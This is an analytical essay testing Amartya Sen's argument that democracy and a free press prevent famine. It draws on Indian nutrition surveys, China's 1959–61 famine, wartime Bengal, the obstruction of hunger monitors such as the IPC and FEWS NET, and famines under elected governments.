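Comparing crude death rates is also a problem because they depend on how old a population is. *M Curve comparisons and decompositions* (2022) describes the crude death rate as the sum of the death rates at each age, weighted by the size of each age group. India's rate was 6.4 per thousand in 2024, according to Vision IAS's *Sample Registration System (SRS) Statistical Report 2024* (2026), while China's was 8.04 in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. By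 Dreze and Sen's method, China would now have 2.3 million excess deaths a year, although its people live much longer than India's. China's death rate is higher because its population is older.

Life expectancy does not depend on a country's age structure. *A comparison of mortality transition in China and India, 1950–2021* (Chaurasia, 2024) uses United Nations estimates to compare the two countries. In 1950 life expectancy was 43.7 years in China and 41.7 in India. The gap widened until 1986 and then narrowed until 2017. China's advantage in the 1980s was real, but Dreze and Sen happened to make their calculation for the year when the gap was widest. Multiplying their annual figure of 3.9 million by the number of years since independence, as Mao's admirers in effect did, therefore gives far too high a total.

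Chaurasia also found that India had reduced mortality mainly among the young, with slow progress between the ages of 35 and 90. The remaining gap with China therefore has a lot to do with health care for older adults, so the same comparison today would be a poor guide to hunger.

None of this shows that democracy itself stood in the way. Sri Lanka, which held elections with universal suffrage before independence, introduced free or subsidised food for everyone in the 1940s and greatly expanded its medical services. In 1985 its life expectancy was 70 years, about the same as China's, at a similar income.

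### How much undernutrition remains?

The National Family Health Survey is India's main source of data on child nutrition. The government released the sixth round in May 2026, based on fieldwork in 2023–24 that covered about 679,000 households (NDTV 2026). Stunted children are too short for their age, which usually reflects long-term undernutrition. Wasted children are too thin for their height, and underweight children weigh too little for their age. The figures up to 2019–21 come from a table that the Ministry of Women and Child Development gave to Parliament, and those for the latest round come from Outlook India's *India’s Double Burden*.

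| Survey | Stunted | Wasted | Underweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | 52% | 17.5% | 53.4% |
| 1998–99 | 45.5% | 15.5% | 47% |
| 2005–06 | 48% | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| 2015–16 | 38.4% | 21% | 35.8% |
| 2019–21 | 35.5% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| 2023–24 | 29.3% | 19% | 31.8% |

The first two survey rounds left out the oldest of the under-fives, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest. Still, stunting has fallen a long way in thirty years, while wasting has not fallen. Severe wasting dropped from 7.7 to 5.2 percent between the last two rounds. The recent fall in stunting is surprisingly large given that the share of underweight children hardly changed, so some caution about the height measurements is warranted.

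India's wasting rate is in the IPC's Emergency range even in an ordinary year, but its death rate, less than 0.2 per 10,000 people a day, is far below that range. Wasting usually suggests a recent shock, such as a failed harvest or an epidemic, but India's rate has stayed between 15 and 21 percent for three decades, so it must have more permanent causes.

The figures for calories are better. The United Nations counts people as undernourished if their habitual diet provides too little energy for a normal active life. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026 Report*, UN agencies put the share of undernourished Indians at 21.1 percent in 2004–06 and 9.8 percent, or roughly 140 million people, in 2023–25. The Wire reported that the 2024 edition of the UN report gave a figure of 194.6 million, but the agencies revise earlier estimates as new data arrive,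 so the difference between editions does not measure progress.

A diet can provide enough calories and still be inadequate. NDTV's *India's Undernourished Population Falls 42%, But Cost Of Food Big Challenge* (2026) reports that about 520 million Indians cannot regularly afford a healthy diet. In the family health survey, only 15.3 percent of children aged 6 to 23 months had an adequate diet, which Business Standard's *NFHS-6* identifies as the main gap.

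### India's objections to hunger rankings

The Global Hunger Index, which the charities Concern Worldwide and Welthungerhilfe publish, ranked India 102nd of 123 countries in 2025. Indian governments have repeatedly rejected the index. They point out that three of its four indicators (stunting, wasting and child mortality) concern only children, and say that the fourth, undernourishment, relies on an opinion poll of 3,000 people. They also prefer the wasting figures from the Poshan Tracker, a government system that records children's measurements at childcare centres. In December 2023 it covered 74 million children and classed 6 percent as wasted.

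The first complaint has some merit, since dirty water and infection also stunt and kill children, and "hunger" is a loose name for the combination. The complaint about the poll is weaker. The publishers reply that the undernourishment estimate rests mainly on food supply data that governments themselves report. The Poshan Tracker includes only children the centres register and measure, while the family health survey samples households across the country. The Tracker classed 36 percent of children as stunted, which is no better than the survey's figure.

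India's exact rank does not matter much, because it depends on which other countries are in the list and how the publishers weight the indicators. The wasting rate, which depends on neither, was 18.7 percent in 2024, the highest in the world, according to a UN estimate reported by Down To Earth (2025). India's own survey gives nearly the same figure.

### Why the pressure is weaker

The government runs this survey itself, so it almost certainly knows about the problem. In Sen's terms, the information effect is present but most of the incentive is missing.

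A drought begins in a particular season and gets worse from month to month, so newspapers have something new to report. Chronic undernutrition has no clear beginning, and Dreze and Sen observed that it raises sickness and death rates but remains "primarily a statistical picture", which makes it hard to turn into big news. A stunted child often looks younger than he is, and in a village where many children are short, even his parents may not think anything is wrong.

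It is also hard to say who is responsible for chronic undernutrition. When the monsoon fails, an opposition party can demand that the chief minister open relief works by next week. But a child may be stunted because his mother was undernourished during pregnancy, because he had repeated diarrhoea, because he was fed little but rice after his first six months, or for all of these reasons. Dealing with these causes involves several departments and two or three levels of government over a period of years, so each official can truthfully say that someone else also failed.

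People affected by chronic undernutrition live in every district and do not suffer at the same moment. A drought gives a region's farmers and labourers one urgent demand, but parents of undernourished children have no comparable occasion to protest together, and the children cannot vote.

Famine is quicker and cheaper to prevent than chronic undernutrition. Replacing the incomes lost in a drought is fairly cheap, and the need ends with the next good harvest. Preventing chronic undernutrition means paying for health workers, clean water and food for small children every year. Much of the benefit comes after the next election, when another government may get the credit.

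### Evidence from television news and American voters

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, provide the best-known evidence on how the news treats slow disasters. They checked which of about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002 appeared on American television network news. The networks covered about 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 percent of droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill almost 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.

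The direction of this bias is much more certain than its size, so the ratio should not be taken literally. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of the number of deaths, in which extra deaths raise the chance of coverage only slowly, so it takes an enormous number of them to make up for a moderate disadvantage in coverage.

"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" tests whether news coverage changes how governments act. Disasters that get more coverage may also be those where people need more help, so the paper uses two instruments for coverage, the Olympic Games and the time networks gave to their top stories. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American relief. A disaster on the busiest news days needed six times as many as one on the quietest.

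American viewers don't elect Indian governments, and Indian regional papers do report local droughts, as Besley and Burgess's results suggest. The study therefore probably understates how much attention a drought gets in its own country. It may overstate the attention chronic hunger gets, because it includes only events recorded as disasters, which would exclude a district where a third of the children are stunted every year.

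Healy and Malhotra compared county votes in the U.S. presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county. They found that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness, which suggests that voters notice help but overlook the losses a government has prevented.

Feeding a pregnant woman properly is more like disaster preparedness than relief, because it prevents illness and low birth weight, which makes its benefit hard to see. By contrast, a family receives subsidised grain every month and knows which government provides it, which may be why Indian states distributed more of it around elections. If voters reward what they can see, politicians have more reason to supply cheap rice than to ensure that a health worker visits every infant. This would help explain why India has made more progress on calories than on wasting or infants' diets, although poor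 sanitation could produce a similar pattern.

### Starvation deaths and their disputed causes

A named victim of starvation can briefly make hunger newsworthy, as happened during the Bihar drought. In *Starvation and India's Democracy*, the political scientist Dan Banik (2007) examined how much this publicity achieves by comparing two poor, drought-prone districts, Kalahandi in Orissa and Purulia in West Bengal. Kalahandi became notorious in 1985, when newspapers reported that a woman there had sold her young sister-in-law for 40 rupees, and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited the area. Reports of starvation deaths continued for years.

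Kalahandi had an active free press, competitive elections and national attention. Banik found that these brought special programmes and visits by politicians, but that officials put much of their effort into denying that anyone had starved. He judged Purulia more successful at preventing starvation deaths, although fewer journalists wrote about it. The ruling left-wing parties there were well organised in the villages, and elected village councils could tell the administration about families in trouble. Two districts are too few to separate these influences from other differences between the states, but Kalahandi is clear evidence that publicity does not always produce a competent response.

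Officials can almost always attribute a death from hunger to something else. An undernourished person usually dies of an infection, so a doctor can honestly write "malaria" or "tuberculosis" on the certificate. Sometimes officials cite food in the dead person's stomach, or grain in the house, as proof that the person did not starve. This standard would also rule out starvation for most victims of the great famines. A better question is whether the person would have survived the illness if properly fed, but nobody can answer that with certainty for an individual.

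The same dispute arose in the eastern state of Jharkhand in September 2017, when an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died. Officials had cancelled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. Her mother said she had died asking for rice, but the state government attributed her death to malaria. Activists and researchers connected with the Right to Food Campaign later listed 42 hunger-related deaths in 2017 and 2018, and linked 25 of them to problems with Aadhaar. They worked from news reports and local inquiries, so the list is certainly incomplete, and some of the causes remain uncertain.

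The evidence about the lost rations is firmer. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in areas of Jharkhand with some 15 million beneficiaries. Ration shops in some areas began to require a biometric check before others did. The requirement alone did not reduce theft of grain, but it cut benefits by about 10 percent for households that had not previously registered an identity number. The experiment did not measure deaths, but it shows how an administrative rule can take food from many poor families without causing anything that looks like a disaster.

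Within weeks, the publicity about Santoshi Kumari led the central government to tell the states not to deny people rations for lack of an Aadhaar number. Her case did more to change the rule than the smaller amounts of grain that many more families had been receiving.

### Courts, the 2013 law and competition between parties

Indian institutions have sometimes acted on chronic hunger without waiting for a crisis. During a drought in Rajasthan in 2001, the government held tens of millions of tonnes of grain in storage while people nearby went hungry. The People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, asked the Supreme Court to order the grain's release, arguing that the constitutional right to life includes a right to food. In November 2001 the court turned the benefits of existing food programmes into legal entitlements and ordered every state to serve cooked lunches in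 government primary schools. It also appointed commissioners to check whether the states obeyed.

The case began with a drought, but its main results have been permanent. Chronic hunger usually gives campaigners no specific failure to point to. After the court order, they could name a state that had missed a deadline. The litigation is evidence that a democracy can respond to chronic hunger, but because judges do not face elections, it is only partial evidence that voters cause that response.

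Parliament went further with the National Food Security Act of 2013. Up to 75 percent of the rural population and 50 percent of the urban population can claim 5 kg of grain per person a month at very low prices, and since 2023 they have received it free. The law also covers school lunches, food for small children and maternity payments. Shrinivas, Baylis and Crost, in *Food Transfers and Child Nutrition*, estimate that the larger rations prevented stunting in about 1.8 million children, partly because families that spent less on grain could buy other food. But the government still sets the number of beneficiaries from the 2011 census, which leaves out many people because the population has grown considerably since then.

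State politics provides the strongest evidence that elections can help. Two regional parties have competed closely in Tamil Nadu for decades. One won the 1967 election after promising cheap rice, and a government led by the other greatly expanded free school lunches in 1982. After 2004, Chhattisgarh, a poor state in central India, transferred its ration shops from private dealers to village councils and cooperatives. Its chief minister became known as the "rice man" and won re-election in 2008. Chhattisgarh's two main parties were less than three percentage points apart in each state election from 2003 to 2013.

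Dreze and Khera (2015), in *Understanding Leakages in the Public Distribution System*, measured leakage by comparing the grain the government released to ration shops with the amount households said they received. The missing share fell from about 52 percent in 2004–05 to 9 percent in 2011–12 in Chhattisgarh, but only from 54 to 42 percent in India as a whole. In Bihar it was 91 percent in 2004–05, despite years of hard-fought elections, and then fell to 24 percent under a new government. Close electoral competition evidently does not reduce leakage until a party decides it can win votes by running the ration shops honestly.

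Electoral competition has done less for the youngest children. Down To Earth's *Don't waste the future* (2026) blames poor execution of existing programmes more than small budgets. Politicians can also lose votes by improving the food these programmes serve. In 2015 the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, a state with some of India's highest rates of child undernutrition, rejected a proposal to serve eggs in childcare centres because many influential voters there object to eggs on religious grounds.

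## What happens when rulers cut off news of hunger?

India's government surveys its undernourished children and publishes the results, even when they embarrass it. In 1958–61 China's rulers faced no elections and read no independent newspapers, and they kept taking grain from villages where people were starving. Premise 3 of Sen's argument, that journalists find the signs of famine and publish them, cannot be true in such a country. Where the state also controls the food supply, the lack of news can help cause a famine, because officials distribute grain according to false figures.

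### How China's leaders lost track of the harvest

By the late 1950s the Chinese state controlled the production and distribution of all food. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that farmers, about 80 percent of the population, could not own land, store grain at home, trade it or move away, and that they ate in communal kitchens. Around November each year the state took its share of the harvest for the cities, exports and reserves. The villagers lived on the rest until the next harvest.

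During the Great Leap Forward, officials reported record harvests to please their superiors, and the state demanded more grain. The share of the harvest it took rose by about 24 percent in 1958 and another 28 percent in 1959, although output per person fell by some 15 percent that year. Villages ran out of grain. A local leader who reported this risked being accused of hiding food, because many leaders had under-reported earlier harvests to keep more for their own people. The party ran harsh campaigns against hiding grain, so exaggerating the harvest was often safer than reporting it truthfully.

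In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine. Meng and colleagues know of no other high-level leader who did. Mao dismissed him, and the party began a campaign against officials suspected of sharing his doubts. The leadership did not take his warning into account when it set that autumn's grain procurement. Mao had also cut meetings of the Politburo's Standing Committee, the small group that decided on procurement, from two a week to six a year.

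Death rates peaked in the first half of 1960, but the government did not begin a systematic response until that summer. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more than it exported. It also used up 30 million tons of reserves, enough to feed nearly 160 million people for a year on the paper's generous estimate of what people need. The government therefore had the means to prevent many of the deaths.

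Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million in the studies that Meng and colleagues cite, slightly higher than Ó Gráda's range. The toll is uncertain partly because the government restricted reports of the famine and played down the number of deaths.

In January 1962, Mao said the leadership needed democracy to learn what was happening below, a remark Sen quotes. He meant open discussion within the party, not elections. But his explanation is incomplete, because Peng had told the leadership about the danger and lost his post for it.

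### Quotas that could not respond to a bad harvest

Meng and colleagues argue that high procurement and a poor harvest were not enough to cause the famine. They calculate that the countryside kept about 2,329 calories per person a day from the 1959 harvest, and that people needed roughly 804 to survive. The survival figure is debatable, but the amount kept also exceeded their estimate of 1,871 calories for heavy labour. The harvest data come from official statistics that the government corrected after Mao's death. If these figures are even roughly right, some villages must have kept far more than others.

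They also found that provinces that produced more grain per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years. To avoid relying on inflated harvest reports, they estimated output from weather, soil, land area and rural population. Data on survivors from the 1990 census support the finding, since counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer people born around the time of the famine.

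They explain this by the way the state set its quotas. It fixed each area's quota before the harvest, based on past output, and took a larger share from productive areas. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so the figures behind a quota could be two years old. The table shows, in tons of food, their invented example of two farming regions and a city that each need 100.

| | Region A | Region B | City |
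|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year (80% chance) | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year (20% chance) | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Food the state takes (−) or supplies (+) every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The state aims to give everyone the same average amount, 134 tons. In a bad year the country still harvests 336 tons and needs only 300. But region A, which grows the most food, does not have enough to eat, because its harvest has fallen by 50 tons while its quota has stayed the same.

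False reports make this worse. Suppose officials in region A exaggerate, so that the state expects 264 tons instead of 240 and still plans to leave the region 134. It will take 130 tons, and in a bad year region A will have only 70 left.

Meng and colleagues tested the idea using data from 19 provinces for 1954 to 1964. They used output from two years earlier and recent growth to estimate the harvest the state would have expected, then subtracted the actual harvest to get the shortfall. Death rates were fairly flat where harvests met expectations and generally rose as the shortfall grew. They estimate that the quota system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, depending on the controls. The estimate is rough because they had to reconstruct the government's expectations, and it leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes.

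Local officials sometimes underreported harvests to keep grain and sometimes overreported them to win promotion. Fixed quotas gave them less reason to lie, because the quota did not depend on that year's report. But this also meant that an honest report of a failed harvest did not change the quota. Reporters free to travel to a district and publish what they saw would have given Beijing a source that did not depend on the officials it distrusted.

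### Did ambitious officials take more grain?

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure how much officials' career incentives drove the excessive procurement. They compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by lower-ranking alternate members. Alternates stood to gain a great deal of status and privilege from promotion, while full members had little chance of reaching the Politburo. Kung and Chen reported that in provinces under alternates, excess procurement was about 3 percent higher and the excess death rate was 1.11 per thousand people higher. They attributed 16.83 percent of the excess death rate to political rank.

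These numbers are not safe to use, because the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors in the article may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are no longer available. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had already retested the idea by comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership, who should otherwise be similar. He found a difference in procurement three times as large as the average difference between all full and all alternate members.

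The later design is better, but it comes from one of the original authors, and China had only a few dozen provincial leaders to compare. Career incentives probably did increase procurement, since officials had obvious reasons to please Mao. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths resulted. These doubts only slightly affect the findings of Meng and colleagues, who used Kung and Chen's measure of political purges as one of several controls. Their estimate without those controls is 42.6 percent.

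### Wartime censorship in Bengal

The government of Bengal censored the press in 1942–43 but did not silence it completely. A cyclone and storm surge devastated the coastal district of Midnapur on 16 October 1942. According to Ó Gráda, the news took nearly a fortnight to reach a senior minister in the Bengal government. Officials withheld the full extent of the damage until January because the details could have helped the Japanese. They also censored or closed newspapers that supported the Quit India movement for immediate independence, and fined or imprisoned their editors.

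The authorities did not ban reports of the Bengal famine. Calcutta's two leading English-language dailies, the *Statesman* and *Amrita Bazar Patrika*, printed assembly debates, prices and news of local conditions throughout 1943. But for months the *Statesman* also repeated the official view that hoarders were to blame, and it praised ministers' efforts. Its coverage began to change in July. In August its editor, Ian Stephens, published photographs of starving people, which made headlines around the world.

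H. S. Suhrawardy, the minister responsible for food supplies, had a partly unselfish reason for denying the shortage. He argued that talk of a shortage would cause panic and hoarding. In February 1943 another minister had pushed up the price of rice by announcing that Bengal was millions of tons short. But months of reassurance did not bring the price down, probably because traders had their own information about the crop. The denials were more likely to mislead people who could have demanded relief.

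Censorship also kept the news from people in Britain. The *Statesman* complained on 5 October that until about two weeks earlier, the British public had hardly been allowed to know about the famine in Bengal. The war cabinet knew, because the Secretary of State for India had asked it for grain shipments on 31 July, but censorship shielded it from public anger that might have made it act. Even after the photographs appeared, the cabinet refused to divert ships. Relief expanded later that autumn under a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, who used the army to distribute food. Publicity may have helped, but the change of viceroy and the approaching harvest make its effect hard to isolate.

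### Why rulers silence a press they could learn from

Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, modelled the cost of media capture, in which those in power control the news organisations that should report on them. Suppose *n* independent outlets hold proof that the government has failed. If all the others keep quiet, an outlet that publishes has an exclusive story, worth *a* in sales and advertising. The government must therefore offer every owner the full value of an exclusive. Giving an owner one unit of benefit costs the government τ units, because bribes and favours are risky and wasteful. If *r* is the value of staying in office, the government will buy silence when

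*n* × τ × *a* < *r*.

For example, suppose an exclusive is worth 1 million to a newspaper, the government must spend 2 for every 1 of benefit a newspaper receives, and holding office is worth 12 million to the government. Silencing five newspapers costs 10 million, so the government does it. Silencing seven would cost 14 million, so it does not try. Buying only six of the seven would achieve nothing because the last one would publish.

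Rulers can thus capture the media cheaply where there are few independent owners, where outlets earn little from readers and advertisers, and where the state can easily reward or punish owners through licences, advertising contracts or newsprint. They are also more tempted to do so when office is very valuable. Besley and Prat concentrated on payments, but threats can cost a ruler even less. Mao did not need to pay owners because the party owned the press.

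The model explains why rulers hide bad news from voters but not why they accept losing that information themselves. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) addressed this in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*. A dictator needs to know which officials are doing their jobs, and a free press can tell him. But the public reads the same newspapers and may overthrow him. A dictator with plenty of oil income can tolerate bad administration and has more to lose, so they predicted that he would allow less press freedom. Using data on the same countries over time, they found that the media were less free where oil was more abundant, especially in non-democracies.

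China in 1959 fits this theory poorly. It had little oil, and its government depended on the work of its officials, so Mao should have had a strong reason to permit freer reporting. Perhaps he thought the political danger outweighed the benefit. He may also have believed the harvest figures, in which case he would not have known how much censorship was harming him.

### Blocking the people who count the hungry

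A government can often suppress news of a famine more easily by stopping hunger surveys than by silencing newspapers. If nobody can measure children for malnutrition or record deaths, journalists have much less proof to publish. Alex de Waal's *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) reports that authorities try to stop or manipulate famine warning systems almost everywhere such systems operate, and that most large famines have struck where freedom of expression was low. AI developers may have similar control over evidence of the harm their systems do.

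Sudan's army-backed government headed the group that analysed the IPC's data in the country. On 23 December 2024 it withdrew from the IPC, a day before the IPC published findings that famine had spread to five areas. In its letter, the government accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that damaged the country's "sovereignty and dignity" (Reuters, *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report*, 2024). The foreign ministry also complained that the IPC lacked field data (statement summarised in JURIST, *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN*, 2024). Civil war had made data hard to collect, but the government could not conclude from missing data that people had enough to eat.

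In Myanmar, the military junta pressed researchers not to collect information about hunger and aid workers not to publish it, The Japan Times (2024) reported. The IPC removed its assessment of the country from its website because it feared for the researchers' safety. Aid workers later told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that more than 100,000 children in Rakhine state were acutely malnourished. In Yemen, UN agencies had no recent assessment of areas controlled by Houthi rebels in November 2026, according to Mediafax's *Avertisment ONU*. Renewed fighting had made these areas harder to reach, so a gap in the data is not always deliberate.

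Journalists can sometimes supply the missing news. GIJN, a network of investigative reporters, describes how journalists gathered evidence that hunger monitors cited in identifying a famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan.

### The interruption of FEWS NET

The United States created FEWS NET in 1985 after famine in Ethiopia. Its analysts combine data on crops, rainfall, food prices and fighting to forecast hunger about eight months ahead in more than 30 countries (Kent, 2025, *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*). The network does not need local governments' cooperation. In an interview carried by the radio station WYSU (2025), de Waal said it is also faster and more rigorous than the IPC.

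In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and FEWS NET lost its funding. Its staff lost their jobs, and its website and data went offline. Sudan's government had left the IPC only a month earlier, so the country lost its main alternative source of forecasts when it was most useful. Daniel Maxwell, a food security specialist who sits on the IPC's Famine Review Committee, told Kent that the freeze on food aid was doing more immediate harm than the loss of FEWS NET. But he expected aid agencies to struggle to decide where to send any remaining food.

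The network had usually published dozens of reports a year. During the shutdown it published one, in May, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*. It relaunched its website in June and gradually resumed its work.

A narrower interruption in famine reporting followed in 2026. The United States froze nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia in January, accusing Somali officials of seizing food. FEWS NET issued an alert about Somalia in May, but its page on the country had no updates after July. In August the network's regular forecast of food aid needs also omitted Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, three countries whose aid Washington had cut, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

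Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior American aid official, suspected that the administration did not want its own analysts "documenting the damage of their own decisions". The State Department said coverage varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. Aid groups and former officials protested, and on 31 August the department told NPR that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that publicity helped. By November the network was again warning of severe hunger elsewhere, and *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* (allAfrica, 2026) describes its detailed forecast for Ethiopia.

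Konyndyk's suspicion is unproven, but a government that is a monitor's only funder can silence it by withdrawing its money, without bribing or threatening anyone. A second monitor limits the damage. The IPC kept reporting on Somalia, and in November it lowered its assessment of the famine risk in Baidoa but estimated that 5.3 million Somalis faced severe food shortages (Global Issues, *Somalia*, 2026).

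In *Why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI*, an engineer at FEWS NET told Ferris that some governments and agencies have asked why AI cannot forecast famine more cheaply. A cheaper forecast might survive a budget cut, but it would still depend on price reports and nutrition surveys from places where the authorities obstruct data collection.

### Famines that everyone knew about

Some famines continue even when the world knows about them. In 2025 the IPC identified famines in Gaza and Sudan, the first time it had recorded two at once. Masri, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It’s failing*, found that donors were often slow to respond to the IPC's warnings. By the end of October 2025, aid agencies had received only $10.5 billion of the $29 billion they needed for the people most at risk, according to allAfrica's *New FAO-WFP Report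 Warns of Shrinking Window* (2025).

These cases refute the idea that news alone prevents famine, but Sen's argument also depends on the incentive effect. More information will not change what foreign donors or an army besieging a town want. Donors can ignore a warning without losing the votes of the people it concerns, and the army may already know that the town's residents are starving.

Early warning can evidently help even without competitive elections, if someone is willing to act on it. In 2016, when Ethiopia had an authoritarian government, FEWS NET's warnings of a severe drought there helped donors position food early. Emanuel (2025), in *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom*, says that nobody died of starvation. That is hard to verify, but the country did avoid a repeat of its 1980s famine.

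News of hunger helps much less when donors withdraw. The World Food Programme used to feed about 2 million people in Somalia each month, partly with American money. By August 2026 it was giving half rations to 350,000, Konyndyk told NPR. Sudan, Yemen, South Sudan, Somalia and northern Nigeria have appeared repeatedly on the UN agencies' list of hunger emergencies since 2022. Food and nutrition aid to the five fell by about 62 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Mediafax.

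## Have famines occurred in democracies?

Sen's claim concerns governments that hungry people can vote out, not foreign donors or besieging armies. The direct way to test it is to look for famines under elected governments. Critics have proposed several, including Bihar in 1966–67, but the evidence on deaths in Bihar is too poor to test the claim. Six other cases are more useful.

The Polity dataset, compiled by American political scientists, scores each country from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy) according to how it chooses its rulers and what limits their power. Researchers usually treat a score of 6 or more as a democracy. The score does not measure press freedom. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed all five of the later cases as Partly Free at the time.

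| Case | Polity score | Deaths | Main victims | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1845–51 | 3 (United Kingdom) | about 1 million, at most 1.5 million | labourers and smallholders | British voters did not hold their government responsible |
| Bangladesh, 1974 | 8 in 1973, −2 in 1974 | 26,000 to 1.5 million | landless labourers | rulers ran little risk of losing office; the state had little grain |
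| Southern Sudan, 1986–89 | 7 | about 250,000 in 1988 | Dinka | the government helped to cause the famine |
| Malawi, 2002 | about 5 | hundreds to tens of thousands | rural poor | officials misjudged the harvest and acted late |
| Niger, 2005 | 6 | unknown | small children in farming and herding families | the government refused to give food away |
| Madagascar, 2021 | 6 in 2018, the last year scored | unknown | farmers and herders in the far south | the state barely reached the area |

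### Ireland

The United Kingdom of the 1840s had a parliament, a free press and a government that could lose an election. Ireland elected 105 members of the House of Commons, but fewer than one Irish person in a hundred could vote. The country's Polity score of 3 does not reflect this, because Polity does not measure how many people can vote.

The state was able to feed people. Robert Peel's government bought American maize in the first winter of the blight, and few people starved. Lord John Russell's government employed more than 700,000 people on relief works in March 1847, and that July its soup kitchens fed about 3 million a day. A general election took place that summer. By the autumn the government had closed the kitchens and shifted the cost of relief onto Irish local taxes, although the famine continued for years.

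British readers knew about the famine from newspaper reports and drawings of starving villagers. But many of them blamed Irish landlords or the habits of the Irish poor, and after a financial crisis in 1847 they were even less willing to pay for relief. Sen's argument depends on people who are not starving finding famine intolerable and blaming the government for it, but most British voters did not react this way to the famine in Ireland.

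### Bangladesh

Sheikh Mujibur Rahman's party won 293 of 300 seats in Bangladesh's March 1973 election, amid reports of rigging, so it had little to fear from the opposition when floods and rising rice prices brought famine the next year. A law passed in February 1974 allowed censorship and detention without trial, though newspapers still reported starvation.

In the autumn the government opened almost 6,000 gruel kitchens, which at their peak fed more than 4 million people. But it held little grain, and the United States delayed food aid because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba. Officials put the deaths at 26,000. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir estimated 1.5 million, including deaths in the months after the famine. Sen cited an estimate of 80,000 to 100,000 for Rangpur district alone, which makes the official figure hard to believe.

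Mujib declared a state of emergency on 28 December 1974 and made the country a one-party state a few weeks later. Polity scores describe a country as of 31 December, so the −2 for 1974 may owe much to an emergency that began after the famine had ended. Using that score to exclude Bangladesh from the list of democracies that had famines means relying on evidence from after the famine.

### Southern Sudan

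Sudan is the most damaging case for Sen's claim. Several parties competed in the parliamentary election of April 1986, and Khartoum had a lively press. Yet the government of Sadiq al-Mahdi obstructed relief and backed the militias whose raids, as Keen described, stripped the Dinka of their cattle and food. The usual estimate of 250,000 deaths in 1988 alone is rough, because relief agencies produced it without a count.

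The authorities cancelled the vote in about half of the southern constituencies because of the civil war. In *Famine Crimes* (1997), de Waal argued that northern politicians and newspapers showed little interest in the southerners' deaths. Floods in Khartoum in August 1988 killed far fewer people but attracted much more attention and aid.

A defender of Sen could answer that a state at war with part of its own territory is not a functioning democracy. That argument works for the areas the rebels held, but many of the worst deaths occurred among Dinka who had fled north to towns in southern Kordofan, where the government was in control and food was available.

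### Malawi, Niger and Madagascar

The three later cases were much smaller, and they may not all have been famines.

Malawi's government sold almost its entire grain reserve in 2000 and 2001, partly on the advice of foreign lenders who thought the reserve too large and too costly. The 2001 maize harvest then fell by about a third. Officials greatly overestimated the cassava and sweet potato crops and expected them to fill the gap. Newspapers and churches reported hunger for months before the president, Bakili Muluzi, declared a disaster in February 2002. Donors held back aid because they suspected corruption in the grain sales. Ó Gráda puts the deaths below a thousand, while Stephen Devereux and Zoltán Tiba (2007) reported estimates in the tens of thousands. Muluzi's party kept the presidency at the next election, in 2004.

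In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja won re-election in December 2004, just as the first warnings appeared. In the spring of 2005, crowds in the capital protested against a new tax on basic foods, and the government gave up most of it. The government was less responsive to hunger in the countryside. It sold grain there at reduced prices, but people had no money to buy it, and for months the government refused to hand out food free. In August Tandja told the BBC that his people looked well fed.

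Nobody established how many died in Niger. Surveys by Médecins sans Frontières found that in some districts about two children per 10,000 were dying each day, the usual emergency threshold for young children at the time. But child mortality in Niger was very high even in ordinary years, when it did not make news. About 180 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five, or about one per 10,000 a day. The surveys therefore suggest that child deaths roughly doubled in the worst-hit districts.

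In southern Madagascar, IPC analysts estimated in 2021 that about 14,000 people were in Phase 5 after several years of drought, but they did not classify any area as in Famine. There is no reliable count of deaths. The south is poor, far from the capital and has hardly any usable roads, so journalists and relief lorries had trouble getting there. The crisis is better evidence of a weak state than of a famine that voters tolerated.

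### Gaza, 2025

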